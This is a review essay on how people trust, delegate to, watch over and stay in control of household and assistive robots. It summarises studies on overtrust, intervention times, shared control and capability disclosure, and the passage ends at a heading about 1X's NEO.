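A machine could estimate how much a particular person trusts it and respond when that trust doesn't match its ability, instead of giving everybody the same information. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues built such a system for a program that labels pictures of things like cats and ships, and call it closed-loop trust calibration (*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, 2025). One network estimates whether the program's label is correct. Another predicts the person's trust from the program's accuracy, its confidence and whether the person has gone along with its requests. A third part decides whether to ask the person for help.

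In the first round, the researchers tested a simpler version that asked for help whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold dropped by five points if the person ignored a request and rose by five if the person stepped in without being asked. In the second round, a network trained on data from the first decided whether to ask for help, using the predicted trust and the program's confidence to estimate whether the person would help.

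Sixteen engineers and scientists from HRL Laboratories took part, eight in each round. Each did two sessions of 50 pictures with a program that was right 80% of the time. The program used the trained self-assessment in one session and the raw probability of its chosen label in the other. The table shows the averages from the first round.

| Per session of 50 pictures | Raw probability | Trained self-assessment |
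|---|---|---|
| Person took over needlessly | 9.4 times | 4.1 times |
| Person let an error through | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| Final labels correct | 90% | 95% |

Stated trust was also about 34% higher with the trained self-assessment, and about 52% higher in the second round. Appropriate reliance improved along with trust, as people made fewer needless takeovers and missed fewer errors.

However, both sessions used the loop, so the comparison shows the value of accurate self-assessment but not whether responding to a person's trust adds anything. The rule from the first round could be harmful in a home, because an owner who trusts the robot too much and ignores its requests would receive fewer requests. Participants also saw the program's answer after every picture, which is far more feedback than an owner gets from a robot that works while they are out.

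### Trust and delegation over time

A person's overall trust in a robot poorly predicts what they will delegate to it. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), 400 people decided whether to let a simulated drone choose where to fly or give up a few points to take control. The drones differed in capability and in how readily they took risks. Participants saw the results of five search missions, then made the same decision for mapping and firefighting missions whose results they did not see.

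Half of the participants knew they were working with a robot. A statistical model based only on their overall trust fitted their delegation choices much worse than one that also included how capable they thought the drone was, how much risk they thought it took, and what they would have chosen themselves. Cautious people delegated less to a drone they thought took risks, while people who preferred the riskier option delegated more to it. The other half believed another person was flying the drone, although the same software controlled its choices. They reported higher trust but did not delegate significantly more often.

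A similar gap appeared when people faced a choice like a robot owner's. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 engineering students an AI system's answers to questions about seven videos. After each one, the students rated their trust and said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar task, use it and check the result, or delegate fully. They gave one of the two highest trust ratings 217 times, but in 172 of those cases (79%) they still chose to check or reject, and usually they chose to check.

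Willingness to delegate also rose during the session, although trust showed no such trend. Each further video raised the odds of choosing more delegation by about 22%, so the odds were about 3.3 times as high at the seventh video as at the first. The true increase could be much smaller or larger, and Chiatti and colleagues can't say whether the students were learning, getting comfortable or getting tired. The students' choices also had no consequences. If the same drift happens with a household robot, asking owners how much they trust it won't reveal that they are supervising it less.

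Participants who also got an editable diagram of how the AI had interpreted the video were more willing to delegate, but their delegation did not match their trust any better. The groups were small, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Still, it gives designers reason to doubt that owners will supervise more carefully when they have more to inspect.

Only a longer study can show whether such changes last. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) followed six blind people who walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. The robot steered throughout. When a crowd or an object blocked the way, the participant could speak to people nearby or press a button to make the robot either say "Excuse me, please move" or ask for help.

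On average, participants gave the robot 48% of these requests in the first week and 77% in each of the next two, but individuals varied widely. One woman let the robot speak every time for all three weeks because she disliked calling out to strangers. One man went from 20% to 100% after the first week, while another went from none to 57% and then down to 12.5%. Several participants said that the robot's voice carried better than their own in a noisy room.

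Participants also learned to read the robot's movements. One worked out that the robot shuffled back and forth when it was looking for a way through, so she waited instead of stepping in. This supports the idea that people learn a robot's limits by using it. But the study concerned who should speak, not whether to trust the steering, and the researchers did not measure whether each choice was the better one. The main lesson for research on home robots is that a single session can miss changes over time. Most of the change in this study's average came between the first and second weeks.

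### When people follow a robot that has failed

The best-known evidence against counting on informed users to rely on a robot appropriately comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had volunteers follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. According to GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot. It led some volunteers into the wrong room and drove in circles. With several others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although the volunteers had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs.

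Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016). The often-repeated claim that everybody followed it applies only to a smaller group. Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 26 people in that group followed the robot, two never left the room and the researchers removed two from the study. Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

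Most said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody could have programmed it to lead people astray, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Telling people that the robot was broken was a crude way to disclose its capabilities, and it didn't work for some of them. However, The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' own doubts. The volunteers, mostly students, may have known that they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought that following was part of the experiment.

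Simulated evacuations gave very different results. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that 75% of people followed a robot towards an exit when it had made no earlier mistake and no crowd was running the other way. That fell to 60% after a mistake, and to under 12% when there was both a mistake and a crowd. Wagner, who also worked on the staged fire, says attempts to confirm the simulations with physical robots have had mixed results. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people depend on a robot more when they feel they are in real danger. If so, the staged fire is weak evidence of how an owner would calmly decide whether a robot should carry a vase.

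People can also overtrust a robot when there is no alarm. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants had to decide what to do when a home healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. Many said they would follow the robot even when they suspected a malfunction, whether it explained a lot or very little.

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, used a task closer to the household jobs that robot foundation models attempt. They showed 326 people videos of an arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their own payment on either the robot or a coin flip. The researchers combined each bet with the participant's confidence in it to get a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the average score changed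 after people saw one failure.

| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle, then froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug instead | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash instead | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash instead | +0.19 |

The differences between the five failures fall just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. If the pattern is real, people judge a robot by how smoothly it moves rather than by how much harm the failure does. Leaving a bottle on the table does no harm, but throwing a thermos in the trash may mean that its owner loses it. Yet 42% of those who saw the thermos go into the trash said that the robot had succeeded. Vision-language-action models do sometimes pick the wrong object, so owners may well miss such mistakes or forgive them too easily.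 However, a person controlled the arm in all the videos, which the researchers did not tell the participants, so the failures were acted out rather than produced by a learned policy.

Two successful videos restored participants' confidence, and 95% then bet on the robot with at least medium confidence. After one failure and two successes, the simple average used earlier puts the robot's success rate at about 60%, so betting on the robot over a coin flip is right. But leaving a robot alone can require a success rate well above 50%, and in the earlier cost comparison it made sense only above about 86%. An owner who stopped watching because of those two successes would be relying on the robot too much.

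People can also rely on a system too little. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes research on "algorithm aversion," in which people avoid a system after seeing it make a few mistakes, even though it does better than the alternative. A maker therefore can't get owners to rely on a robot appropriately by always making it sound less capable, because some owners already use it too little.

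### How wording changes the decision

Small changes in what a robot says can have a large effect, even when they convey nothing useful. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated evacuation with 240 people recruited online. The robot had already led them on a pointless detour, and a crowd was running the other way. The "no message" figure comes from an earlier study with the same set-up.

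| What the robot said | Followed it |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| "... because I am a robot?" | 25% |
| "... because I am an emergency robot?" | 32% |
| "... because I know the closest exit?" | 44% |

The increases for the first two messages could be due to chance, but those for the last two were significant. The most persuasive message was also misleading. The robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's, but participants couldn't check this. In a second experiment, a long explanation of what the robot knew persuaded no more people than the short one and delayed participants by about seven seconds.

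In another example, Conlon and colleagues used five labels, with "fair" meaning that the robot was about equally likely to exceed or fall short of what the user wanted. But people's use of the automatic mode did not differ significantly between "fair" and "very good." The clear difference was between the two bad labels and the other three. An owner who hears "fair" may therefore conclude that the robot can be left unsupervised.

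Numbers avoid this ambiguity, but people can misread them too. Sheidlower and colleagues' participants felt most confident at estimated rates averaging only about 76%. Those participants saw a count and a percentage together, so we can't tell from the results which form people understand better. A simple test would give some owners "succeeds 85% of the time," others "fails 3 times in 20," and others a range such as "fails between 1 and 8 times in 20." It would then compare how often each group chose to watch the robot, because people may say they understand a wording and still not change what they do.

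### An experiment that would settle the matter

No experiment described so far let people choose among leaving a real robot alone, watching it, teaching it and doing the job themselves. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) offers part of a design for one. Before each delivery of medicine, its participants decide whether to let a robot work alone, with a 75% chance of success, or steer it themselves. They also have pills to count, so attention they give the robot is taken from another task, as it would be at home.

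A decisive experiment would put a robot running a foundation model in people's homes for at least four weeks and have them ask it to do jobs it had never tried there. Participants would start with a sum of money and lose some of it for breakages and for time spent watching or teaching the robot. One group would get no information, one would see the robot's record, one would hear the robot's own estimate, and one would get both. A fifth group would follow a fixed rule, such as watching the robot do each new job three times before leaving it alone.

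The main measure would be how much more each choice costs than the lowest-cost option. With the invented costs used earlier and a job that comes up twice, an owner who leaves an 80% reliable robot alone instead of watching it incurs an extra cost of 2 per use. The researchers would need to know the true success rate to calculate this, so they would have to repeat each job many times in the same room. They would also ask people how much they trust the robot and how well they predict it will do, to see whether either answer is a good substitute for observing their behavior.

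If the informed groups lost less than the group without information, the case for disclosure would be much stronger. If the fixed rule did just as well, makers could build it into the robot, and owners wouldn't need to see the numbers. Jobs where the robot's estimate was badly wrong would need a separate check, to see whether people had learned when to ignore it.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose good information reduces unwatched failures from 20% of jobs to 15%. The study would need about 900 jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, if all jobs were independent. But jobs in the same home are not independent, and even a slight correlation of 0.05 between them raises the number to about 4,650. That means 56 homes in each group, each running three jobs a day for four weeks. Comparing just two groups would take 112 homes, nearly four times as many as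 Figure rented for its own trials.

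## Whether a person who is watching can prevent failures

Suppose an owner has understood the robot's record and decided to watch whenever the robot handles glasses. Watching takes time on every job, so it is worthwhile only if the owner notices trouble, understands it and acts before anything breaks. The earlier cost comparison assumed that a watcher prevents the harm in 70% of failures. The actual share depends heavily on how fast the failure happens.

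### The time an intervention takes

To intervene, the watcher has to notice that something has changed, judge whether it is a problem, reach the control and wait for the robot to respond. There has to be enough time for all of this between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm.

The table uses invented times to compare two failures. In one, a glass starts to slip from the gripper while the owner stands nearby. In the other, a robot carrying frozen food stops at a closed door while the owner is in another room.

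| Step | Slipping glass | Closed door |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 s | 90 s |
| Judging | 0.4 s | 15 s |
| Reaching the control | 0.8 s | 30 s |
| Robot's response | 0.3 s | 2 s |
| Total | 2.0 s | 137 s |
| Time available | 1.0 s | 600 s |

The attentive owner loses the glass, but the inattentive owner saves the food with more than seven minutes to spare. Keeping a finger on the stop button might cut the reaching time to 0.1 seconds, but the total would still be 1.3 seconds. Once the glass leaves the gripper, it falls from a 90 cm counter to the floor in about 0.4 seconds, and stopping the robot can't prevent that.

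An earlier sign would change the result. If the gripper closed too near the rim four seconds before the glass began to slip, the owner would have five seconds to react instead of one. But the owner would have to know that a grip near the rim can make the glass slip.

### How quickly people react

People can be slow to react even when they are standing in front of a robot. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. They programmed it to make certain errors, such as not putting a cup under the machine, and it made others on its own. The 49 participants visibly reacted to 42 of the 43 errors, but on average their first reaction came 18.8 seconds after the error became recognizable on video. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very long delays probably raised the average.

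A first reaction could be just a smile or a lean forward, so people might take even longer to step in. But some people may have noticed an error before they showed it. Many of the errors also unfolded slowly. In one case, the arm dropped a coffee capsule, went through the motions of loading it, closed the machine and brewed plain water. Anyone who missed the drop had several more chances to notice the error.

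People who are looking for mistakes also hesitate. In *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025), 33 people asked a robot to put a bottle or can on a plate and had to say "stop" if it did the wrong thing. The researchers had the robot make a mistake in two thirds of the trials. On average, people stopped it 5.1 seconds after the start of the action when it went for the wrong object, and after 15.2 seconds when it chose the wrong plate. These times include the robot's movements before its mistake became visible.

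In half of the trials, the robot's screen-based eyes showed a small image of whatever the robot was looking at. The image could reveal a wrong choice of plate about ten seconds before the arm's movement did. A few people stopped the robot at that point, but most seemed to notice the image and wait for the arm to confirm the mistake because they weren't sure what the image meant. On average, people stopped the robot only 0.85 seconds sooner with the images than without them.

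Research on partly automated cars shows a similar gap between seeing and acting. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 drivers in a simulator. In some drives, the car controlled its own steering and speed while the drivers kept their hands off the wheel. The researchers had told the drivers that the car could not respond to hazards. In these drives, they looked at pedestrians and turning cars at least as soon as when they were driving themselves, but they braked or steered about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later when they had to avoid a crash. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels another 9 to 14 metres in that time.

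Keeping a hand on the control may help. Hussain, Large and Harvey studied silent failures, in which a car's system can no longer cope but gives no warning because it hasn't detected the problem. Lee and colleagues found that drivers reacted faster with their hands on the wheel than off it. An owner who has to find a phone and open an app before stopping a robot is much less prepared to step in than a driver in either position.

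### Why a reliable robot is harder to watch

These experiments were short, and participants met frequent errors or hazards. A good household robot might work for weeks without a serious mistake, which makes watching it harder. Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Citing experiments from around 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She added that operators stop monitoring a system effectively after it has worked well for a long time.

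Automation also takes away the practice that people need to take over. Bainbridge observed that manual skills fade without use, and that an operator who has only been watching lacks a detailed picture of what the process is doing. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. An owner who looks up when a robot beeps has a few seconds to do the same, and may not have used the robot's manual controls for months.

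Recent driving research supports much of this. Lee and colleagues describe a 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and others in which drivers pressed a button when they saw a hazard. Overall, they did about as well in a partly automated car as when driving manually. But with automation their performance declined faster, as they raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

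On real roads, drivers may initially pay more attention with partial automation than without it, according to AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior*. After six to eight weeks of use, they paid less attention on undemanding roads than they had at first. In a four-week trial described in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, two groups became more distracted as they used the system, while a third was highly distracted throughout. Owners may therefore watch a new robot carefully for the first few weeks and less carefully after that.

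Asking people to prove they are watching may not help. Bainbridge noted that plants sometimes tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but that people can write down numbers without taking them in. If an app asked a robot's owner to tap "still watching" every five minutes, the owner could likewise tap without paying attention to the robot.

A robot can also appear to be succeeding while a failure develops. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously." A robot could similarly hide that a jar is slipping by repeatedly tightening its grip.

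People are more likely to catch a failure when it is visible, as an experiment with software shows. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee an AI agent that wrote computer programs. People readily caught faults that made a test fail, but often missed faults that the tests did not detect, while remaining highly confident. Seeing a failure may also make people more careful afterwards. One of 12 AI users the researchers interviewed said that a citation of a non-existent article had reminded them to check more thoroughly, but the interviews did not establish how long such caution lasts. Checking code differs from watching a robot arm, but an owner who has just seen the robot drop a cup may also start to watch more closely.

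### Whether experience helps

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, January 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with moderate experience and five experienced operators. Each person supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels in four missions, and could step in once per mission by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The robot got stuck in three of the missions, once in a narrow tunnel, once at a dead end and once near an obstacle on a slope. In the fourth, it kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one.

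Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other groups, usually in response to an obvious sign such as the robot standing still. More experienced people gave the robot time to free itself and placed their points better. In the narrow-tunnel mission, for example, novices and people with moderate experience often sent the robot back into the tunnel that had trapped it.

The researchers then ran each simulation forward to see how much more the robot explored. It covered significantly more ground after help from the experienced and moderately experienced groups than when it worked alone. Help from novices made no significant difference. In the mission where the robot never got stuck, it did better alone than with human help, and only a few people noticed its poor choice of tunnel.

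Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices nevertheless averaged 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for the middle group. Owners' confidence may therefore be a poor measure of whether they are ready to supervise a robot.

These results are tentative because only five of the operators were experienced. The analysis also treats each person's four missions as independent, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Waiting helps mainly when failures are slow. An expert who gives a stuck robot another 20 seconds may avoid an unnecessary detour, but waiting even two seconds when a glass is slipping is a mistake.

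### Whether the correction is better than the robot's own movement

Stepping in at the right moment helps only if the person then does something useful. In *Q-OIL* (November 2026), Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues analysed how eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks that involved picking things up, placing them and fitting parts together. All eight had used remote robot controls before. They watched about 2,000 attempts and could take over at any time with a hand controller.

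To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference policy to do each task well. They also trained a network to estimate the value of any movement in any situation, assuming the reference policy would finish the task afterwards. The reward came only at the end and was smaller for later successes, so a higher value meant a faster expected route to success. A correction counted as "better" if the person's movement had a higher value than the robot's.

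By this measure, the person's movement was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the person. Choosing between the two movements at random would give 50%, so the corrections were helpful overall but unreliable. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was farther from success at the end than when the person took control.

The measure may undervalue a sound method that differs from the reference policy's, such as grasping an object from the other side. It also counts movements regardless of what was at stake. A clumsy correction that keeps a vase from falling may slow the job, but the vase's owner would call it a success. The percentages therefore don't measure the share of failures in which a watcher prevents harm.

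The analysis also shows that people took over when the robot's progress had levelled off or gone backwards over the preceding stretch. The robot's latest movement was about equally good whether or not they took over. Jiang and colleagues' novices also waited for the robot to stop making progress. Waiting works when a robot is stuck at a door, but a glass often slips while the job seems to be going well.

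Help can also cause new errors. In a study by Stiber and colleagues, people physically assisted a coffee robot after 44% of its errors. The robot couldn't recognize what they had done, and some of their attempts caused further mistakes, for which the participants blamed the robot.

### Watching more than one robot

A person watching two robots also has to choose where to look. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people as they watched recordings of two robots for eight minutes. Each robot had three camera views, which showed it doing tasks such as tidying a kitchen or living room, or searching a hallway for a missing person.

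People mostly watched a few of the six views, and which views they favored varied. The researchers compared how often people switched their gaze to a robot during each kind of activity with the share of time that activity took up. People looked more often than that share would predict when a robot was making precise movements with its arm and gripper, and less often when it was driving or standing still.

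Looking at the gripper makes sense, since that is where things get dropped. But a robot stuck at a door stands still, so it may go unnoticed while another robot is handling dishes. If both robots are handling fragile things, the watcher will miss part of what one of them does. The participants had to talk aloud while they watched, which may have affected where they looked. They also had no way to intervene, so the study can't show how many failures they would have prevented.

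### Ways to help the watcher

Bainbridge proposed an automatic alarm for rare failures because people can't watch for them effectively. For slow failures, the evidence for alerts is good. The learned help requests described earlier improved exploration by a robot that could safely wait. An alert may also need to direct attention to a particular place, as *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* suggests for cars. "Check the left gripper" would save the owner some time finding the problem, but it would still have to come before the glass starts to slip.

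Slower motion gives the watcher more time before a collision. An arm moving at 40 cm per second reaches a vase 20 cm away in half a second. At 8 cm per second it takes 2.5 seconds, just longer than the two-second intervention in the first table. None of these studies tested slower motion with watchers. It wouldn't slow the fall of a dropped glass, and the job would take longer to watch. Slowing down only near people and fragile objects would avoid much of that extra time.

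Robots can also pause safely on their own. Stiber and colleagues' arm stopped when a camera detected a hand in its workspace and continued when the hand was gone. Krüger and colleagues' robot put down whatever it was holding when someone said "stop." This is better than freezing, which would leave a slipping glass in a poor grip. Both systems show that such pauses are practical, but neither study measured how much harm they prevented. For failures that take only seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. The equivalent at home is not letting the robot handle irreplaceable things, such as inherited glasses.

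Telling the person watching which failure to expect should help them notice and judge it faster. The evidence is indirect. Three of the seven people who returned to the coffee robot reacted when it got past a step where it had previously failed, so they had evidently been waiting for that moment. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested windshield displays with 48 drivers during silent failures. One display put boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Another showed the car's planned path. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation, and the boxes raised awareness the most.

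None of these studies gave people a written failure case and then measured how quickly they stopped a robot. Researchers could run a simple experiment in which they tell half of the watchers that the robot tends to grip glasses too near the rim and give the others only its success rate. The difference in stopping times would show how much the description helps.

An AI model could take over the watching, since it doesn't get bored. *Body and Soul* (2026) tested this by having a model called Astra supervise a Xiaomi robot policy. Working alone, the policy had failed in 85 scenes, and the researchers could identify the cause in 79 of them. With Astra supervising, the policy completed 35 of those 79, including 11 of the 29 where it had made a wrong decision and 24 of the 50 where it had carried out the task badly. Some of the 35 might have succeeded on a second try without Astra.

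Astra also hindered the policy. With Astra watching, the policy failed in 11 scenes that it had completed alone, and Astra had intervened in all 11. In one apparent false alarm, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. Owners would need to know an AI watcher's track record, as they would a failure detector's.

### What owners need to know about failures

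Two jobs with the same success rate can require different decisions, depending on how much harm a watcher can prevent. With the invented costs from the earlier comparison and a success rate of 80%, leaving the robot unsupervised costs 10 per use. If a watcher can prevent the harm in 90% of failures, watching costs 6 per use. If failures happen so fast that the watcher can prevent the harm in only 10% of them, watching costs 14, and the owner would do better to leave the robot unsupervised or not use it.

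Owners therefore need to know how quickly a failure does harm and what it looks like, as well as how often it happens. The table gives examples, again with invented times.

| Failure | Time before harm | What the owner sees | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at a closed door | 10 minutes | The robot standing still | Leave it alone, with an alert |
| Throws away a reusable thermos | Until trash collection | What looks like a finished job | Check the trash afterwards |
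| Drops a glass after a poor grip | 5 seconds | The gripper near the rim | Watch for that sign |
| Drops a glass without warning | 1 second | Nothing until it slips | Use plastic or do it by hand |

Makers could collect this information from tests they already record. For each failure, they could measure the time from the first visible sign to the harm. They could also show people without robotics training a mix of clips of failures and successes, and count how many press a stop button before the harm. This would be a best case, because people in a short test expect something to go wrong. To estimate how well owners would do after a month of successful chores, makers would have to repeat the test with people who have lived with the robot that long.

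## What control a user keeps when the robot acts alone

An owner who goes out and leaves the robot working can't catch a falling glass, but still has some control over what happens at home. The word "control" can refer to several different powers:

- choosing the task
- setting limits in advance, such as rooms the robot may not enter
- interrupting the robot while it works
- deciding who may see through its cameras or steer it
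- deciding what it learns from the home

People often have some of these kinds of control without the others. Customers of Tau's cleaning service can put rooms and objects off limits and stop the robot, but they can't refuse the remote operator or the recording. The operator can steer the robot but doesn't choose whose home to clean. If a robot has no internet connection, its owner can be fairly sure that no stranger is looking through its cameras, but can't stop it remotely.

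### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical account of when a person's control over an autonomous machine is more than a formality. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many people agreed that humans should keep such control but not on what it required. Having a person press a button is not enough, because a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a lamp lights up takes part in every attack without deciding anything.

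Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires its behaviour to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the robot, so a robot alone in a flat could meet both.

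Suppose an owner says "tidy up before my parents arrive" and leaves. Two mugs, a pizza menu and a letter from the tax office are on the dining table. The robot puts the mugs in the dishwasher and both papers in the recycling.

The robot followed the instruction but failed the tracking condition. The owner wanted a presentable room and also wanted to keep important documents, though they didn't think to say so. One way to test for tracking is to change the facts and see whether the behaviour changes. This robot would have recycled the letter whatever was in it, so its behaviour did not respond to the owner's reason for keeping it. A task success rate could easily miss this failure, because a clear table would count as a success.

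Tracking is a condition on the people and the robot together, so the owner can make a distinction that the robot can't. Capability disclosure can't make the robot tell a tax letter from a menu, but if the robot's maker has warned that it may throw away loose papers, the owner can put the letter in a drawer or tell the robot to leave the table alone. This works only for failures that somebody has thought to describe.

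Tracing is a problem here because the engineers and the owner each know only part of what matters. The engineers may know that the robot treats all loose papers alike, but they have never seen this table. The owner knows the letter is there but not how the robot treats loose papers. Disclosure can give the owner both pieces of knowledge, provided that it includes the failure case. An owner who has read only that the robot "succeeds 80% of the time" still has no reason to move the letter.

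A robot can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. If a manager at the company knew that the robot recycled documents and sold it anyway, we could trace the loss to someone who understood the risk, but the robot would still not respond to its owner's reasons.

### How much of a task people want to specify

The owner could have avoided the problem by giving more detailed instructions, but detailed instructions can also make a robot take unnecessary steps. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) describes a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medicine, go to room 1201 and give the medicine to the patient. The nurse only wants the medicine delivered, but if the robot meets the patient in the corridor and follows the steps literally, it will go to the empty room first and then come back.

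Their system helps people separate the two. The user describes a task in ordinary words and then as a list of steps. The software removes any step the robot could work out for itself, and the user can put steps back. For each remaining step, the user indicates whether they care about the action or only its result. Finally, the user specifies which steps must happen in a particular order.

Li and Porfirio tested this online with 61 people, who wrote instructions for an imaginary hospital robot. Thirty had to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor, and the other 31 chose their own tasks. In both groups, the software cut the lists of steps by about half. The researchers then moved the objects in the hospital and calculated how many actions the robot would need. For people in the first group whose instructions achieved both goals, the original lists required 25.1 actions on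 average and the final versions required 17.8. These people left more to the robot and would still have got everything they had asked for. But seven of the 28 people in the first group with usable results ended up with instructions that would have missed at least one goal.

People differed in how much they were willing to leave to the robot. Among those who chose their own tasks, 40% restored at least one step the software had removed, and 30% removed at least one it had kept. One participant assumed an autonomous robot could find its own way. Another wrote that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me," because people often make mistakes without precise instructions and a robot would probably make more. A third didn't know what the robot could understand or whether it knew where the rooms were.

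Only 24 people left comments, so the comments show a range of attitudes but not how common each one is. Nobody saw a robot carry out the instructions. Still, the third comment suggests why disclosure matters before the robot starts, because people who don't know what a robot can work out for itself have to guess how much to tell it.

### Sharing control and feeling in control

An owner who is at home can also share control during the task. In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a system for this on Physical Intelligence's π0.5, without retraining the model. The user says what to do, and the model moves the arm towards the object. The user then helps with the grasp or the release, where such models often fail.

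To decide when to hand over control, the system uses a small network that estimates from wrist camera images whether contact is near. If contact is near and the model is about to open or close the gripper, the system alerts the user on a screen and through the joystick. The user can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

While the user is helping, the software combines the joystick command with the movement that the model would have made. In the simplest case, with one direction of movement and bell-shaped uncertainty, the result is a weighted average:

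movement = (v × m + w × u) / (v + w)

Here m is the model's movement and u is the user's. w measures how widely the model's likely movements vary, and v is the uncertainty the designer assigns to the user's command. Suppose the model would move the arm 4 cm to the right, the user wants it to stay still, and w is 1. If v is 0.25, the arm moves 0.8 cm. If v is 4, it moves 3.2 cm, and the user may well feel ignored. The real system applies the same idea to whole stretches of movement. The designer's settings therefore limit how much control a person has through the joystick.

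Seventeen people new to the system used a real robot arm to open a drawer and put away a grape, an avocado, a pen and a tube of toothpaste. They had seven minutes for each attempt.

| Method | Average time | Share of the job completed |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 306 s | 96.3% |
| Assistron | 325 s | 91.3% |
| Spoken instructions only | ran out of time | 13.7% |

With Assistron, people used the joystick 41.7% of the time and spoke for another 14.8%. Song and colleagues describe this as halving active control time. If people using only the joystick were active throughout, Assistron cut joystick time by about 56%, but cut joystick and speaking time combined by about 40%. Participants found Assistron easier and less mentally and physically demanding than the joystick alone. They also trusted it less and scored it lower on an item labelled "wanted," which the researchers interpret as a loss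 of direct agency.

In one incident that helps explain the lower ratings, a user asked for the grape after opening the drawer, but the model kept the arm at the drawer until the user pulled it away. Song and colleagues acknowledge that joystick corrections can't reliably fix the problem when the model has misinterpreted the goal. All their participants were able-bodied, although the system is meant for people with motor impairments.

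"Sense of agency" is psychologists' term for the feeling of causing what happens. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured it in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. When the robot did more of the work, people performed the task better but felt less agency.

Some disabled users make a similar trade-off. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012) had people with spinal cord injuries use an assistive robot arm. The automatic mode took less effort, but participants were more satisfied with the manual one. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) asked people with mobility impairments about robots that feed them and found no preference for partial autonomy over low autonomy. Designers therefore can't assume that the people who need the most physical help want the robot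 to make the most decisions.

But feeling in control is different from having control. A person may feel little control over a robot that does exactly what they would have wanted, or a lot over one whose software discards most of their joystick movements without their noticing. How much control they feel also depends on which kind matters to them. Someone who has to wait for a carer may care more about choosing when to have a glass of water than about steering the gripper.

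### The controls on 1X's NEO

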